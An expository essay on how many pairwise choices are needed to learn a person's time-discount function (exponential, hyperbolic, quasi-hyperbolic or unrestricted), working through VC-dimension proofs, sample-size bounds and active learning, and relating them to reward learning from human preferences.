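# How many choices it takes to learn a person's discount function, and what that means for reward learning from human preferences

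## Discounting, pairwise choices and learning from them

Time discounting is the tendency to value a benefit less because it comes later. Economists study it as time preference or intertemporal choice and psychologists as delay discounting, and both mostly measure it by asking people to choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. Machine learning now relies on similar choices. When engineers cannot specify exactly what a system should aim for, they ask a person, the overseer, to compare two courses of events, then train the system on the answers. The events unfold over time, so the answers depend partly on how the overseer weighs earlier events against later ones. To predict the overseer's future choices, the system has to learn that weighting from a limited number of past choices. Learning theory offers a way to work out how many it needs.

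### Plans and discount functions

Chase and Prasad (2018), in *Learning Time Dependent Choice*, put the problem in a form that allows proofs. A plan is a list of T payoffs, one for each period, and T is the horizon. The overseer gives a payoff that arrives after a delay of t periods the weight D(t), and D is the overseer's discount function. With delays counted from 0, so that the first payoff comes at once, a plan x has the value

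D(0)·x(0) + D(1)·x(1) + … + D(T−1)·x(T−1),

and of two plans the overseer chooses the one with the higher value. Anything the two plans have in common cancels out.

The payoffs here are amounts of value to the overseer, which need not match amounts of money or goods. In *Time Preference*, Cheung (2024) gives the example of a person who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow. That person may dislike waiting, or may get little value from a second apple. This ambiguity cannot arise in Chase and Prasad's setting, because the learner knows the payoffs and only the weights are unknown.

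In unrestricted discounting, the learner knows only that D decreases, so it must find a separate weight for every period. Each of the three standard families instead defines the weights by a formula with one or two parameters.

Under exponential discounting, D(t) = δ^t, with a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, so each further period of delay cuts value by the same proportion. Frank Ramsey and Paul Samuelson developed this model in 1928 and 1937 respectively, and it was economists' working model for much of the twentieth century, according to *Intertemporal Choice* (Ericson and Laibson, 2018).

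Psychologists favour hyperbolic discounting, in which D(t) = 1/(1 + kt) with k > 0. Value falls fast at first and more slowly later, because one more period makes less difference when the wait is already long.

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting gives an immediate payoff the weight 1 and a payoff after a delay t the weight βδ^t. The factor β reduces all delayed payoffs by the same proportion, on top of the exponential discounting δ^t. With β = 1, the model is exponential. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced the formula in 1968 to describe how one generation values the welfare of later ones, and David Laibson applied it to a single person's choices in 1997.

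A plan with payoffs of 4, 0, 6 and 10 over four periods shows how the families of discount functions differ. The parameters are set so that all three overseers give a payoff one period away the same weight, 0.8.

| Discount function | D(0) | D(1) | D(2) | D(3) | Value of the plan (4, 0, 6, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.512 | 4 + 3.84 + 5.12 = 12.96 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.25 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.667 | 0.571 | 4 + 4 + 5.71 = 13.71 |
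| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 8/9, δ = 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.648 | 4 + 4.32 + 6.48 = 14.80 |

Suppose the alternative is a single immediate payoff of 13.5. The exponential overseer takes it and the other two keep the plan. If the alternative is 14, only the quasi-hyperbolic overseer keeps the plan. At 20, all three take the immediate payoff, so a learner learns nothing from that choice about which overseer made it.

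### Preference reversals

Most experiments use a simpler kind of choice, the two-payment question, which offers a smaller, sooner payment or a larger, later one. If the three overseers in the table are offered 10 now or 12 one period later, all three take the 10, because the later payment is worth 12 × 0.8 = 9.6 to each of them. If both payments are delayed by two more periods, the exponential overseer still prefers the sooner payment (6.4 against 6.14), but the hyperbolic overseer (6.67 against 6.86) and the quasi-hyperbolic overseer (7.2 against 7.78) prefer the later one. These two overseers plan to wait for the 12, but reverse their preference and take the 10 once it is available immediately.

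Cheung explains that a quasi-hyperbolic chooser reverses only once the sooner reward is available immediately, while a hyperbolic chooser may reverse some time before. In the example above, delaying both payments by one period is enough to make the quasi-hyperbolic overseer prefer to wait, at 8.64 against 8, but it leaves the hyperbolic overseer indifferent, at 8 against 8.

Ericson and Laibson describe the same pattern with exercise, which takes effort c at the time and brings a health benefit b later. The pattern occurs when δ = 1 and βb < c < b. With c = 6, b = 8 and β = 0.5, exercising today is worth −6 + 0.5 × 8 = −2, so the person doesn't exercise. Exercising tomorrow is worth 0.5 × (−6 + 8) = 1, so the person plans to do it then. When tomorrow comes, exercising that day is worth −2, and the person puts it off again.

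Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces a reversal. An overseer choosing between x after t periods and y after t + 1 waits if D(t+1)/D(t) is larger than x/y. If D(t+1)/D(t) differs between two delays, there are amounts for which x/y lies between the two values, and the overseer will then wait at one delay but not at the other. An overseer who never reverses must therefore have the same ratio, δ, at every delay, which gives D(t) = δ^t. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved the continuous-time version for a consumer who spreads a fixed stock over a stretch of time and keeps reconsidering the plan. The consumer sticks to the original plan only if the discount function falls at a constant proportional rate.

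Strotz's result assumes that the weight on a payoff depends on how far away it is, not on its calendar date. A person may care more about champagne on 26 September because it is a birthday, and that extra weight does not change as the day approaches. Ericson and Laibson therefore call exponential discounting sufficient but not necessary for consistent preferences. A person whose weights on calendar dates are non-exponential but never change is also consistent.

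One session of questions may not reveal what a person will later do. *Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) distinguishes three properties of preferences. Preferences are stationary if the ranking a person makes of two payments on a given day depends only on the amounts and the time between them. They are time invariant if the person would rank payments with the same delays in the same way on any other day. They are time consistent if the ranking of two dated payments stays the same as the dates approach. Any two of these properties imply the third. The reversal in the worked example is a failure of stationarity. If the person's preferences are also time invariant, they will later break their plan; if not, they may or may not keep to it. A learner that collects all its comparisons in one week and uses the fitted discount function a year later relies on time invariance.

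### Learning from a sample of choices

Leslie Valiant's 1984 framework of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning gives a precise way to define how many choices are enough to learn a discount function. Each question asks the overseer to choose between two plans, and is drawn at random from a source that the learner doesn't control and knows nothing about. The learner sees the overseer's answers to m questions and returns a rule for predicting further answers. The rule's error rate is the probability that it mispredicts the answer to the next question from the same source. A family of discount functions is PAC learnable if, for any tolerated error rate ε and failure probability p, there is some m that guarantees an error rate of at most ε with probability at least 1 − p. The same m must work for every overseer in the family and every source of questions. The smallest such m is called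 the sample complexity.

Chase and Prasad use δ for both the discount factor and the failure probability. From here on, δ is the discount factor, p is the failure probability and m is the number of observed choices.

The definition covers even the worst possible source of questions, but it applies only if the overseer belongs to the assumed family and never answers by mistake. It also doesn't require the learner to find the true δ. If questions whose answers differ between δ = 0.8 and δ = 0.9 rarely come up, a learner may settle on the wrong value and still predict nearly every answer.

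In the simplest case, an exponential overseer chooses between x now and y one period later, and waits exactly when δ is larger than x/y. Each question is then a point x/y between 0 and 1, and the learner has to estimate the threshold δ. It can pick any threshold that fits all the answers so far. Its error rate can exceed ε only if the sample missed a stretch of questions just below δ, or one just above it, that has probability ε. The chance that m independent questions all miss one such stretch is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). The chance of missing either stretch is therefore at most 2e^(−εm), which falls to p when m reaches ln(2/p)/ε. With ε and p both at 0.05, that is 74 questions. Cutting p to 0.005 raises the number only to 120, while halving ε doubles it.

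Richer families need more answers, and the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures that richness. A family shatters a set of questions if, for every possible combination of answers, it contains an overseer who would give them. The VC dimension V is the size of the largest set the family can shatter. The threshold family shatters any single question with x/y between 0 and 1, since a patient overseer waits and an impatient one does not. It cannot shatter any set of two questions, so V = 1. For example, if the choices are 5 now or 10 next period, and 8 now or 10 next period, anyone who waits in the second case has a δ above 0.8 and must also wait in the first, so no overseer waits in the second case alone.

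A family is PAC learnable if and only if V is finite. For decades the best general result for a learner that simply returns some member of the family that fits all the answers was a sample size of order (V log(1/ε) + log(1/p))/ε. Lower bounds had no factor log(1/ε): no learner can do with fewer than (V − 1)/(32ε) answers, or with fewer than about ln(1/p)/ε, when ε and p are small. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, closed the gap with a learner that fits many rules to overlapping parts of the data and takes a majority vote. The optimal sample size is of order

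m ≈ (V + log(1/p))/ε,

up to a constant factor. For the three standard discount families V grows only with the logarithm of T, as Chase and Prasad proved, against roughly T itself for unrestricted discounting.

Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, proved that a much simpler procedure reaches the same rate. It splits the data into three equal parts, fits a rule to each and predicts by majority vote. The vote matters in theory because learners that must return a single member of the family cannot reach the optimal rate in general, as Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2024) point out in *Majority-of-Three*. With thresholds, the vote is equivalent to using the middle one of the three. With longer plans, the vote of three fitted discount functions can produce a pattern of choices that no single discount function would, which is a problem for anyone who wants an estimate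 of δ as well as good predictions. Using one fitted function instead increases the V term only modestly, by at most the old factor of log(1/ε), which is about 3 at ε = 0.05.

None of these formulas gives a usable estimate of how many choices are needed. The constant in Rawal and Zhivotovskiy's theorem is ten million, so their bound on the error rate stays above 1, and so is uninformative, until m exceeds ten million. In the threshold example, 74 choices were enough. The formulas do show how the number of choices must grow with a longer horizon or a stricter tolerance.

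### Learning a reward from comparisons

Preference-based reward learning also starts from pairwise choices. It belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. When nobody can write a satisfactory reward function by hand, the designers fit one to an overseer's comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual steps. The overseer sees two trajectories (sequences of states and actions), or segments of them, and picks the better one. A trajectory's return R is the discounted sum of the rewards r(t) at its successive steps: R = r(0) + δr(1) + δ²r(2) + …. Under the Bradley–Terry model (1952), the overseer prefers trajectory A to trajectory B with probability 1/(1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))), which is 50% when the returns are equal and about 73% when A's return is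 higher by 1. The designers then adjust the reward function, usually a neural network, to make the observed choices as probable as possible. Finally, they train a policy, the rule the system uses to choose actions, to maximise the fitted reward, and they often collect more comparisons as the policy changes.

The overseer in this scheme makes mistakes, most often when the options are close in value. In the earlier example, the exponential overseer valued the plan at 12.96 and the immediate alternative at 13.5. This overseer always chooses the alternative under PAC learning as defined above, but only about 63% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model. The two settings also differ in what the learner has to infer. Chase and Prasad's learner is given the payoffs and infers the weights. In the standard formulation of reward learning, the learner infers the payoffs, and the weights are exponential,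 with a discount factor given in the task description.

A PAC guarantee covers predictions about further questions from the same source, but a reward model has to guide the training of a policy. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that this mismatch between how designers fit the reward and how they use it may lead to suboptimal policies. Training steers the policy towards the trajectories that score highest, and the overseer may never have compared anything like them.

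## The proof that three discount models can be learned from few choices

The sample-size formulas above depend on the discount family only through its VC dimension V. If a plan has one payoff for each day of a year, V is 364 for unrestricted discounting and 12 for exponential discounting. Chase and Prasad prove that V grows only with the logarithm of T in the three standard families, using little more than the fact that a polynomial of degree d has at most d roots.

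All the arguments below work with the difference f = x − y between the two plans in a question. The overseer picks x if

D(0)·f(0) + D(1)·f(1) + … + D(T−1)·f(T−1) ≥ 0

and picks y otherwise, so ties go to x. A question is therefore a list of T numbers, positive in the periods where x pays more and negative where y does.

### Unrestricted discounting

For each pair of neighbouring periods, the overseer chooses between 1 − η in period i and 1 in period i + 1, where η is any fixed number between 0 and 1. There are T − 1 such questions. The overseer waits in question i exactly when the ratio D(i+1)/D(i) is larger than 1 − η. Unrestricted discounting allows each ratio to be anything between 0 and 1, whatever the others are, so for any list of answers there is an overseer who would give it. With η = 0.1, for example, an overseer with weights 1, 0.8, 0.76 and 0.6 takes the sooner payment in the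 first question, waits in the second and takes the sooner payment in the third. The family shatters the set of questions, so V is at least T − 1. With 365 daily periods, a learner who has seen the answers to 363 of the 364 questions still can't rule out either answer to the last one.

The upper bound comes from Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*. They studied choice under uncertainty, in which a person compares options that pay different amounts in different states of the world and weights each state by its subjective probability. If periods take the place of states, the options become plans and the probabilities become discount weights. (Chase and Prasad took the bound from an earlier version, *Learnability and Models of Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2018).)

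The proof treats each question as a point in T-dimensional space. By Radon's theorem, any T + 2 such points can be split into two groups so that some weighted average of the first group equals some weighted average of the second. Suppose an overseer picked x in every question of the first group and y in every question of the second. The overseer's value for the shared average would then be at least zero, because it is an average of values that are all at least zero, and also below zero, because it is an average of negative values. No overseer can give those answers, so no set of T + 2 questions is shattered and V is at most T + 1.

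Basu and Echenique's bound also covers some preferences that no single set of weights can represent. For discount functions, where D(0) is positive, the bound falls to T − 1. Take any T questions f₁, …, f_T. If they are linearly independent, some combination c₁f₁ + … + c_T f_T equals the plan that pays 1 now and nothing later, and every overseer gives that plan a positive value. But an overseer who picked y wherever the coefficient c is positive, and x everywhere else, would have to value it at zero or less. If the questions are linearly dependent, some combination with at least one positive coefficient equals the empty plan, and answers chosen by the same rule would give that plan a negative value, although it is worth zero. Either way, at least one pattern of answers is impossible, so V is exactly T − 1.

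### Exponential discounting

With D(t) = δ^t, the quantity that decides the answer is a polynomial in δ of degree at most T − 1:

P(δ) = f(0) + f(1)δ + f(2)δ² + … + f(T−1)δ^(T−1).

The overseer picks x if P is zero or positive at the overseer's own δ. In the earlier example, the choice between the plan (4, 0, 6, 10) and an immediate 13.5 gives P(δ) = −9.5 + 6δ² + 10δ³. This polynomial has one root between 0 and 1, at about 0.818. Overseers whose δ is at or above the root choose the plan, and the rest take the 13.5.

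Some questions have more than one root. Suppose the overseer can have either 140 after one period, or 45 now and 100 after two periods. Then P(δ) = −45 + 140δ − 100δ², with roots at 0.5 and 0.9. An overseer with δ between 0.5 and 0.9 takes the 140. A less patient overseer takes the other option to get 45 now, and a more patient one takes it for the larger total of 145.

Now take n questions. Each polynomial has at most T − 1 roots, so together they have at most n(T − 1), and these roots cut the range from 0 to 1 into at most n(T − 1) + 1 intervals. Within an interval no polynomial changes sign, so all overseers whose δ lies there give the same n answers. Ties at the roots add nothing to the count, because a tiny increase in the immediate payoff of each plan x breaks all ties in favour of x without changing any other answer that matters. Exponential overseers can therefore produce at most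 n(T − 1) + 1 different patterns of answers. To shatter the n questions they would have to produce all 2^n, which requires

2^n ≤ n(T − 1) + 1.

Each extra question doubles the left side but adds only T − 1 to the right, so n cannot go far above log₂ T. In Chase and Prasad's version, V is at most (1 + a)·log₂(T − 1) for any positive a, once T is large enough.

For T = 365, the inequality holds at n = 12, where the left side is 4,096 and the right side is 4,369. It fails at n = 13, where the left side is 8,192 and the right side is 4,733, so V is at most 12.

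The same count measures how easy it is to refute a theory, which is Basu and Echenique's main use for the VC dimension. They imagine a theorist who designs an experiment to impress a sceptical journal editor with a favourite theory. If the theory shatters the experiment's questions, no answers could have counted against it, so the editor should not be impressed. For example, a theorist who favoured unrestricted discounting could ask the 364 questions about neighbouring days, and any answers would fit the theory. Exponential discounting, however, would be refuted by some of the possible answers to any long enough list of questions. On any 30 questions over a year of daily payoffs, exponential overseers can give at most 10,921 of the roughly 1.07 billion possible patterns of answers.

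### The lower bound

To show that V grows with log₂ T, Chase and Prasad construct n questions whose answers go through every pattern as δ rises from 0 to 1. They start with a list of all 2^n patterns in which each pattern differs from the last in a single answer. If the patterns are the corners of an n-dimensional cube, the list is a path along the edges that visits every corner once. Such a path exists for every n.

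The path has 2^n − 1 steps, and the proof assigns each step a value of δ, in increasing order. For each question, it uses the polynomial whose roots are the values of δ at which the answer must flip. Every polynomial of degree at most T − 1 is the difference in value between two plans over T periods, so the question exists if its answer flips at most T − 1 times.

Three periods are enough for two questions. Question A is a choice between 7 now and 10 after one period, and the preferred option changes at δ = 0.7. Question B is the choice above between 140 after one period and the two payments of 45 and 100, and the preferred option changes at δ = 0.5 and again at δ = 0.9.

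| Discount factor | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| δ below 0.5 | 7 now | 45 and 100 |
| δ between 0.5 and 0.7 | 7 now | 140 |
| δ between 0.7 and 0.9 | 10 later | 140 |
| δ above 0.9 | 10 later | 45 and 100 |

All four combinations occur, so exponential discounting over three periods shatters the pair.

Chase and Prasad use a rough limit on the number of flips to get V ≥ log₂(T − 1), which guarantees only 8 at T = 365. Mathematicians know how to build better paths, which spread the flips almost evenly over the n answers. With n = 12, such a path has 4,095 steps and flips no answer more than 342 times. That is within the limit of 364, so V equals its upper bound of 12.

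The saving over unrestricted discounting appears only at longer horizons. For up to five periods, the same two counts give V = T − 1 for exponential discounting, the same as for unrestricted discounting. At six periods V is 4 instead of 5, and over ten years of daily payoffs it is 15 instead of 3,649.

The questions that achieve these values would be strange to ask a person. A polynomial with 342 roots between 0 and 1 and no other roots has coefficients that alternate in sign, so x would give a larger reward than y in one period, a smaller one in the next, and so on for almost a year. The largest difference between the two rewards would also have to be more than 10^100 times the smallest.

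### Hyperbolic discounting

Hyperbolic weights 1/(1 + kt) are not polynomials in k, but clearing the denominators makes them so. Multiplying the overseer's comparison by (1 + k)(1 + 2k)…(1 + (T−1)k), which is positive, doesn't change its sign. With three periods, for instance,

f(0) + f(1)/(1 + k) + f(2)/(1 + 2k)

becomes

f(0)(1 + k)(1 + 2k) + f(1)(1 + 2k) + f(2)(1 + k).

In general, the result is a polynomial in k of degree at most T − 1. Counting its roots as before shows that V is again at most 12 when T = 365.

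The lower bound requires every polynomial of degree at most T − 1 to come from some question. Questions and these polynomials both have T coefficients, so it is enough to check that no two questions give the same polynomial. This is equivalent to checking that only the empty question gives the zero polynomial. Suppose a question gives the zero polynomial. At k = −1/t, every term except the one with f(t) contains the factor 1 + kt and vanishes, so f(t) must be zero. This holds for every t from 1 to T − 1, which leaves only the term with f(0), so f(0) must be zero too. Hyperbolic discounting therefore has the same VC dimension as exponential discounting at every horizon.

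Chase and Prasad's theorem applies beyond these two cases to any family in which the weight of each period is a known polynomial in one hidden parameter. V then grows at most with the logarithm of the highest degree. Having few parameters does not by itself keep V small, and Basu and Echenique point out that some models with a single parameter have an infinite VC dimension. Over T periods V cannot exceed T − 1, but a one-parameter family could reach that limit if its weights varied so erratically with the parameter that they produced all 2^(T−1) patterns of answers to the questions about neighbouring periods. The exponential and hyperbolic families cannot do this over long horizons, because no answer can flip more than T − 1 times as the parameter changes.

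### Quasi-hyperbolic discounting

A quasi-hyperbolic overseer picks x if

f(0) + β·(f(1)δ + f(2)δ² + … + f(T−1)δ^(T−1)) ≥ 0.

The model now has two hidden parameters, β and δ. For a fixed δ, each answer flips at most once as β rises, so n questions produce at most n + 1 patterns of answers. Chase and Prasad allow n + 1 patterns for each of the n(T − 1) + 1 intervals between the roots for β = 1, for a total of (n² + n)(T − 1) + n + 1.

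There is a gap in this step, because the order in which the answers flip can change within a single interval. Take these two questions:

- 6 now or 10 after one period
- 5 now or 10 after two periods

With β = 1, the answers flip at δ = 0.6 and δ ≈ 0.707, so δ = 0.8 and δ = 0.9 lie in the same interval. At δ = 0.8, an overseer's first answer flips to waiting when β passes 0.75, and the second when β passes 0.78. At δ = 0.9 the order is reversed, with the second answer flipping at β ≈ 0.62 and the first at β ≈ 0.67. This interval therefore produces all four patterns of answers, but the published count allows only three.

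Counting regions in a plane repairs the argument. For each δ, the answer to a question flips where

1/β = −(f(1)δ + … + f(T−1)δ^(T−1))/f(0).

(If f(0) is zero, a tiny change to it makes the formula usable without affecting the answers that matter.) The right side is a polynomial in δ, so on a graph with δ on one axis and 1/β on the other, each question becomes a curve. An answer can change only where the overseer's parameters cross a curve, so there are at most as many patterns as there are regions between the curves. If the n curves never crossed, there would be n + 1 regions, and each crossing of two curves adds at most one more. Two different curves cross at most T − 2 times in the relevant range, because their difference is a polynomial of degree at most T − 1 and one of its roots is at δ = 0. The number of patterns is therefore at most

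1 + n + (T − 2)·n(n − 1)/2.

This is always smaller than Chase and Prasad's total, so their theorem still holds. The factor n² is also too small to change the logarithmic growth, since V is at most about log₂ T + 2 log₂ log₂ T.

At T = 365, the region count allows up to 38,131 patterns for 15 questions, and shattering them takes 32,768. For 16 questions it allows up to 43,577, but shattering takes 65,536, so V is at most 15. The published formula gives an upper bound of 16. V is also at least 12, because the family includes exponential discounting as the case β = 1. The extra parameter therefore adds at most three to the VC dimension.

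### How many choices a year of daily payoffs requires

Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989), proved a version of the sample-size bound with explicit constants. If the learner returns any member of the family that fits all the observed choices, it is enough to observe

m = the larger of (4/ε)·log₂(2/p) and (8V/ε)·log₂(13/ε)

choices. With ε = 0.05, the second expression is about 1,284 for each unit of V. That makes 15,403 choices for V = 12 and 467,223 for V = 364. The first expression is only 426 at p = 0.05, so the demand for 95% confidence adds nothing to either figure.

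These numbers are larger than they need to be, because the formula uses only V and ignores what the root count shows about the number of patterns. Blumer and colleagues derive it from a stronger statement. Let N(2m) be the largest number of answer patterns that the family can produce on 2m questions. The probability that some member of the family fits all m observed choices and still has an error rate above ε is at most

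2·N(2m)·2^(−εm/2).

The number 2m comes from adding an imaginary second sample of m questions to the first. A rule with an error rate above ε would probably make at least εm/2 mistakes on the second sample. If it made none on the first, all its mistakes fell in the second half of the 2m questions. A random shuffle of the questions puts them all there with probability at most 2^(−εm/2). Rules that agree on all 2m questions make the same mistakes, so there are at most N(2m) separate ways to fail.

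For exponential and hyperbolic discounting at T = 365, N(2m) is at most 2m × 364 + 1. The failure probability then falls to 0.05 at m = 992. The region count gives a similar figure for quasi-hyperbolic discounting. For unrestricted discounting, the calculation below uses the general limit N(2m) ≤ (2em/V)^V.

| Discount family, T = 365 | V | Choices that suffice, from V alone | Choices that suffice, from the number of patterns |
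|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential or hyperbolic | 12 | 15,403 | 992 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic | 12 to 15 | 19,254 (for V = 15) | 1,432 |
| Unrestricted | 364 | 467,223 | about 164,000 |

These figures are all worst-case. They hold even for sources that consist of the strange questions in the lower-bound construction, and a learner facing ordinary questions may need far fewer choices.

The numbers in the table are also only sufficient, so they don't prove that unrestricted discounting is harder to learn. Proving that requires a number of choices below which every learner fails. Blumer and colleagues derive one for questions drawn with equal probability from a shattered set, where the learner can only guess the answers to questions it hasn't yet seen. With ε and p at 0.05, their bound implies that learning unrestricted discounting over 365 periods takes at least 294 choices. Since 294 is less than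 992, the two results are too loose to establish a difference at this horizon. They do establish one over ten years of daily payoffs, because unrestricted discounting requires at least 2,938 choices and 1,132 are enough for exponential discounting.

### Finding a discount function that fits

To learn from a small sample, the learner must be able to find a discount function that fits it. This is simple for exponential and hyperbolic discounting. The learner computes the roots of the m polynomials, uses them to divide the parameter's range into intervals, and tests one value from each interval.

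With quasi-hyperbolic discounting, the learner has to solve a system of polynomial inequalities in both β and δ. Chase and Prasad use Grigor'ev and Vorobjov's algorithm from *Solving systems of polynomial inequalities in subexponential time*. For N polynomials of degree less than d in v unknowns, with coefficients no larger than 2^M, its running time is at most of order M(Nd)^(v²). Here there are two unknowns, so the exponent is only 4. All three families can therefore be learned in polynomial time as well as from few choices. Unrestricted discounting can also be learned in polynomial time, since linear programming can find a decreasing list of weights that fits the data, but the families differ in how much data they need.

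### Two-payment questions

The logarithm disappears if the overseer only ever answers two-payment questions. Suppose the choice is between a after s periods and a larger payment b after s + g periods. An exponential overseer waits if bδ^g is larger than a, that is, if

δ > (a/b)^(1/g).

Each question has a single threshold for δ, just as when the payments were one period apart, so V = 1 at any horizon.

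A hyperbolic overseer waits if b/(1 + k(s + g)) is larger than a/(1 + ks), which rearranges to

k·(a(s + g) − bs) < b − a.

If the expression in brackets is zero or negative, everyone waits. Otherwise, everyone whose k is below a single threshold waits, so V = 1 again.

If the sooner payment is immediate, a quasi-hyperbolic overseer waits when βδ^g > a/b. If both payments are delayed, β cancels and the condition is δ^g > a/b. After taking logarithms, the boundary of each condition is a straight line in the plane with axes −ln β and −ln δ. Three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, but shattering three questions requires eight, so V is at most 2. The pair of two-payment questions used above to show the gap in the proof is shattered, so V is exactly 2 at any horizon of three or more periods.

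For unrestricted discounting, V remains T − 1 even when only two-payment questions are allowed. The questions used to show that V is at least T − 1 all have two payments, and each uses a different pair of neighbouring periods.

For exponential and hyperbolic overseers, this reduces the problem to estimating one threshold. As in the earlier example, 74 choices are enough at ε = p = 0.05, whether the payments are days or decades apart.

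When plans have more than two payments but not one every day, V depends on s, the number of periods in which the two plans differ. By Descartes' rule of signs, a polynomial with s non-zero terms has at most s − 1 positive roots, whatever its degree. The same limit holds for hyperbolic discounting, because clearing the s denominators in a question leaves a polynomial of degree at most s − 1. So n questions can be shattered only if 2^n ≤ n(s − 1) + 1. If the plans in each question differ in at most ten periods, V is at most 5, even if those periods are spread over a century. The logarithmic growth in T therefore comes from plans that differ in many periods, not from a long horizon alone.

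### What the theorem assumes

The guarantee depends on several conditions, and the rest of the argument about reward learning turns on whether they hold.

- The learner knows every payoff in both plans, and the overseer's value for a plan is a weighted sum of them. If the plans list amounts of money, this means that twice the money has twice the value. Basu and Echenique make the corresponding assumption of risk neutrality in their setting, and note that V would rise if the learner also had to infer how the person values money. A reward learner doesn't know the payoffs at all.

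- The overseer always picks the plan with the higher value. One slip can produce a set of answers that no discount function in the family fits, and then the learner has nothing to return.

- The learner knows which family the overseer belongs to. Chase and Prasad stress that the learner must know the polynomials that generate the weights and be ignorant only of the parameters. If the polynomials are private to the overseer, the learner is no better off than with arbitrary weights. For a learner that fits an exponential function to a hyperbolic overseer, the theorem offers no guarantee.

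- The source draws the questions independently, and future questions come from the same source. The learner takes them as they come, although one that can choose its questions needs far fewer.

The last condition matters even when a learner's predictions have been perfect so far. Suppose every question offers a payment now or a larger one next period, and the sooner payment is always less than 80% of the later one. Overseers with δ = 0.8 and δ = 0.95 wait every time, so a learner that confuses them makes no mistakes on these questions. However, a payment of 100 that arrives after 30 periods is worth 0.12 to the first overseer and 21 to the second. If the next question involves such a payment, the learner may be badly wrong despite its perfect record.

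## Fewer questions when the learner chooses them

The guarantees so far are for a learner that takes whatever questions arrive, and it learns nothing new from many of them. If an exponential overseer turns down 70 now to get 100 next period, the learner knows the overseer would also turn down 60 now. Chase and Prasad study two ways to avoid this waste. The learner can choose which of the randomly arriving questions to have answered, or it can write the questions itself.

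### Requesting only some of the answers

When questions arrive in a stream, only the answers the learner requests are counted. A standard procedure, called CAL after Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, requests an answer only if two possible overseers, both consistent with all the answers so far, would answer the question differently. The learner can infer the other answers with certainty, so it learns as much as if it had requested every one.

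In the earlier threshold example, 74 random choices between x now and y next period were enough. Suppose the learner requests an answer only when x/y falls within the range of values of δ that fit the answers so far. This range narrows as answers come in, so fewer questions fall inside it. If x/y is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.8, the learner requests about 8 of the 74 answers on average.

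The saving in general depends on the disagreement coefficient, θ. Take all the overseers in the family who differ from the true one on at most a share R of the questions. A question is contested if two members of this group would answer it differently. The coefficient is the largest ratio, over all values of R, between the share of contested questions and R. In the threshold example, the group consists of everyone whose δ is within R of the truth. The contested questions are those with x/y in the same range, which make up a share of 2R, so θ = 2. With a small θ, contested questions become rare as the learner closes in on the truth. CAL needs a number of answers of order

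θ·log(1/ε)·(V log θ + log(log(1/ε)/p)).

Chase and Prasad found a source of questions for which θ is 2 at any horizon. The source draws T − 1 numbers at random between 0 and 1 and offers two plans whose difference is a polynomial with those numbers as its roots. Two exponential overseers whose discount factors differ by d disagree if an odd number of roots lies between those factors, which has probability (1 − (1 − 2d)^(T−1))/2. The group for a given R therefore extends a distance r on either side of the true δ, where (1 − 2r)^(T−1) = 1 − 2R. A question is contested if at least one root falls within r of the true δ, which has probability 1 − (1 − 2r)^(T−1), or 2R.

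This calculation is for odd T − 1. Chase and Prasad's algebra for even T − 1 contains a small error, but the result holds. With an even number of roots, overseers near δ = 0 and δ = 1 give the same answers, so the two ends of the range can be treated as joined in a circle, and the same calculation applies.

Since V is about log₂ T, the learner needs on the order of log T · log(1/ε) answers, ignoring smaller terms. Each halving of ε adds the same number of answers, whereas it doubles the PAC bound.

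The result does not extend to arbitrary sources, because θ depends on which questions come up. Chase and Prasad know of no way to compute θ in general, and it can be large even with only three periods. Suppose the overseer can have either 102 after one period, or 26 now and 100 after two periods. Only overseers with δ between 0.50 and 0.52 prefer the 102. Now suppose the source consists of 20 equally likely questions of this kind, whose narrow ranges of δ do not overlap. An overseer outside all 20 ranges always turns down the single payment, and each answer rules out only one range. To get the error rate below 5%, the learner has to request all 20 answers. Here θ is 20, and using more and narrower ranges would raise it without limit.

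### Searching for the point of indifference

A learner that writes its own questions can need far fewer of them. It can fix a payment of 100 next period and vary the immediate alternative. An exponential overseer is indifferent when the immediate payment is 100δ. The learner finds this point by binary search, offering the midpoint of the remaining range each time. For an overseer with δ = 0.8, the search goes as follows.

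| Immediate offer | Choice | Range left for δ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | waits for 100 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 75 | waits for 100 | 0.75 to 1 |
| 87.50 | takes the offer | 0.75 to 0.875 |
| 81.25 | takes the offer | 0.75 to 0.8125 |
| 78.13 | waits for 100 | 0.7813 to 0.8125 |
| 79.69 | waits for 100 | 0.7969 to 0.8125 |
| 80.47 | takes the offer | 0.7969 to 0.8047 |

Seven answers leave a range of width 1/128, which places δ within 0.01. In general, an accuracy of ε takes about log₂(1/ε) answers, whatever the horizon. No scheme of two-option questions can do better in the worst case, because seven answers can form only 128 patterns. Each answer could convey more if the question offered more than two options. For example, Imai and Camerer (2016), in *Estimating Time Preferences from Budget Set Choices Using Optimal Adaptive Design*, adapted a format in which people divide money between an earlier and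 a later date.

Chase and Prasad's proof covers any family with one hidden parameter, as long as there are two periods whose relative weight is bounded and always changes with the parameter at more than some minimum rate. Under hyperbolic discounting, the weight of the next period relative to now is 1/(1 + k). This weight changes very little when k is large, falling only from 0.01 at k = 99 to 0.005 at k = 199. The search therefore needs an upper limit on k, which Chase and Prasad omit.

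Learning a quasi-hyperbolic discount function takes two searches, or about 14 answers. The first search compares two delayed payments and gives δ, because β cancels. The second includes an immediate payment and gives βδ. Unrestricted discounting over 365 days would take a separate search for each of 364 weights, or 2,548 answers.

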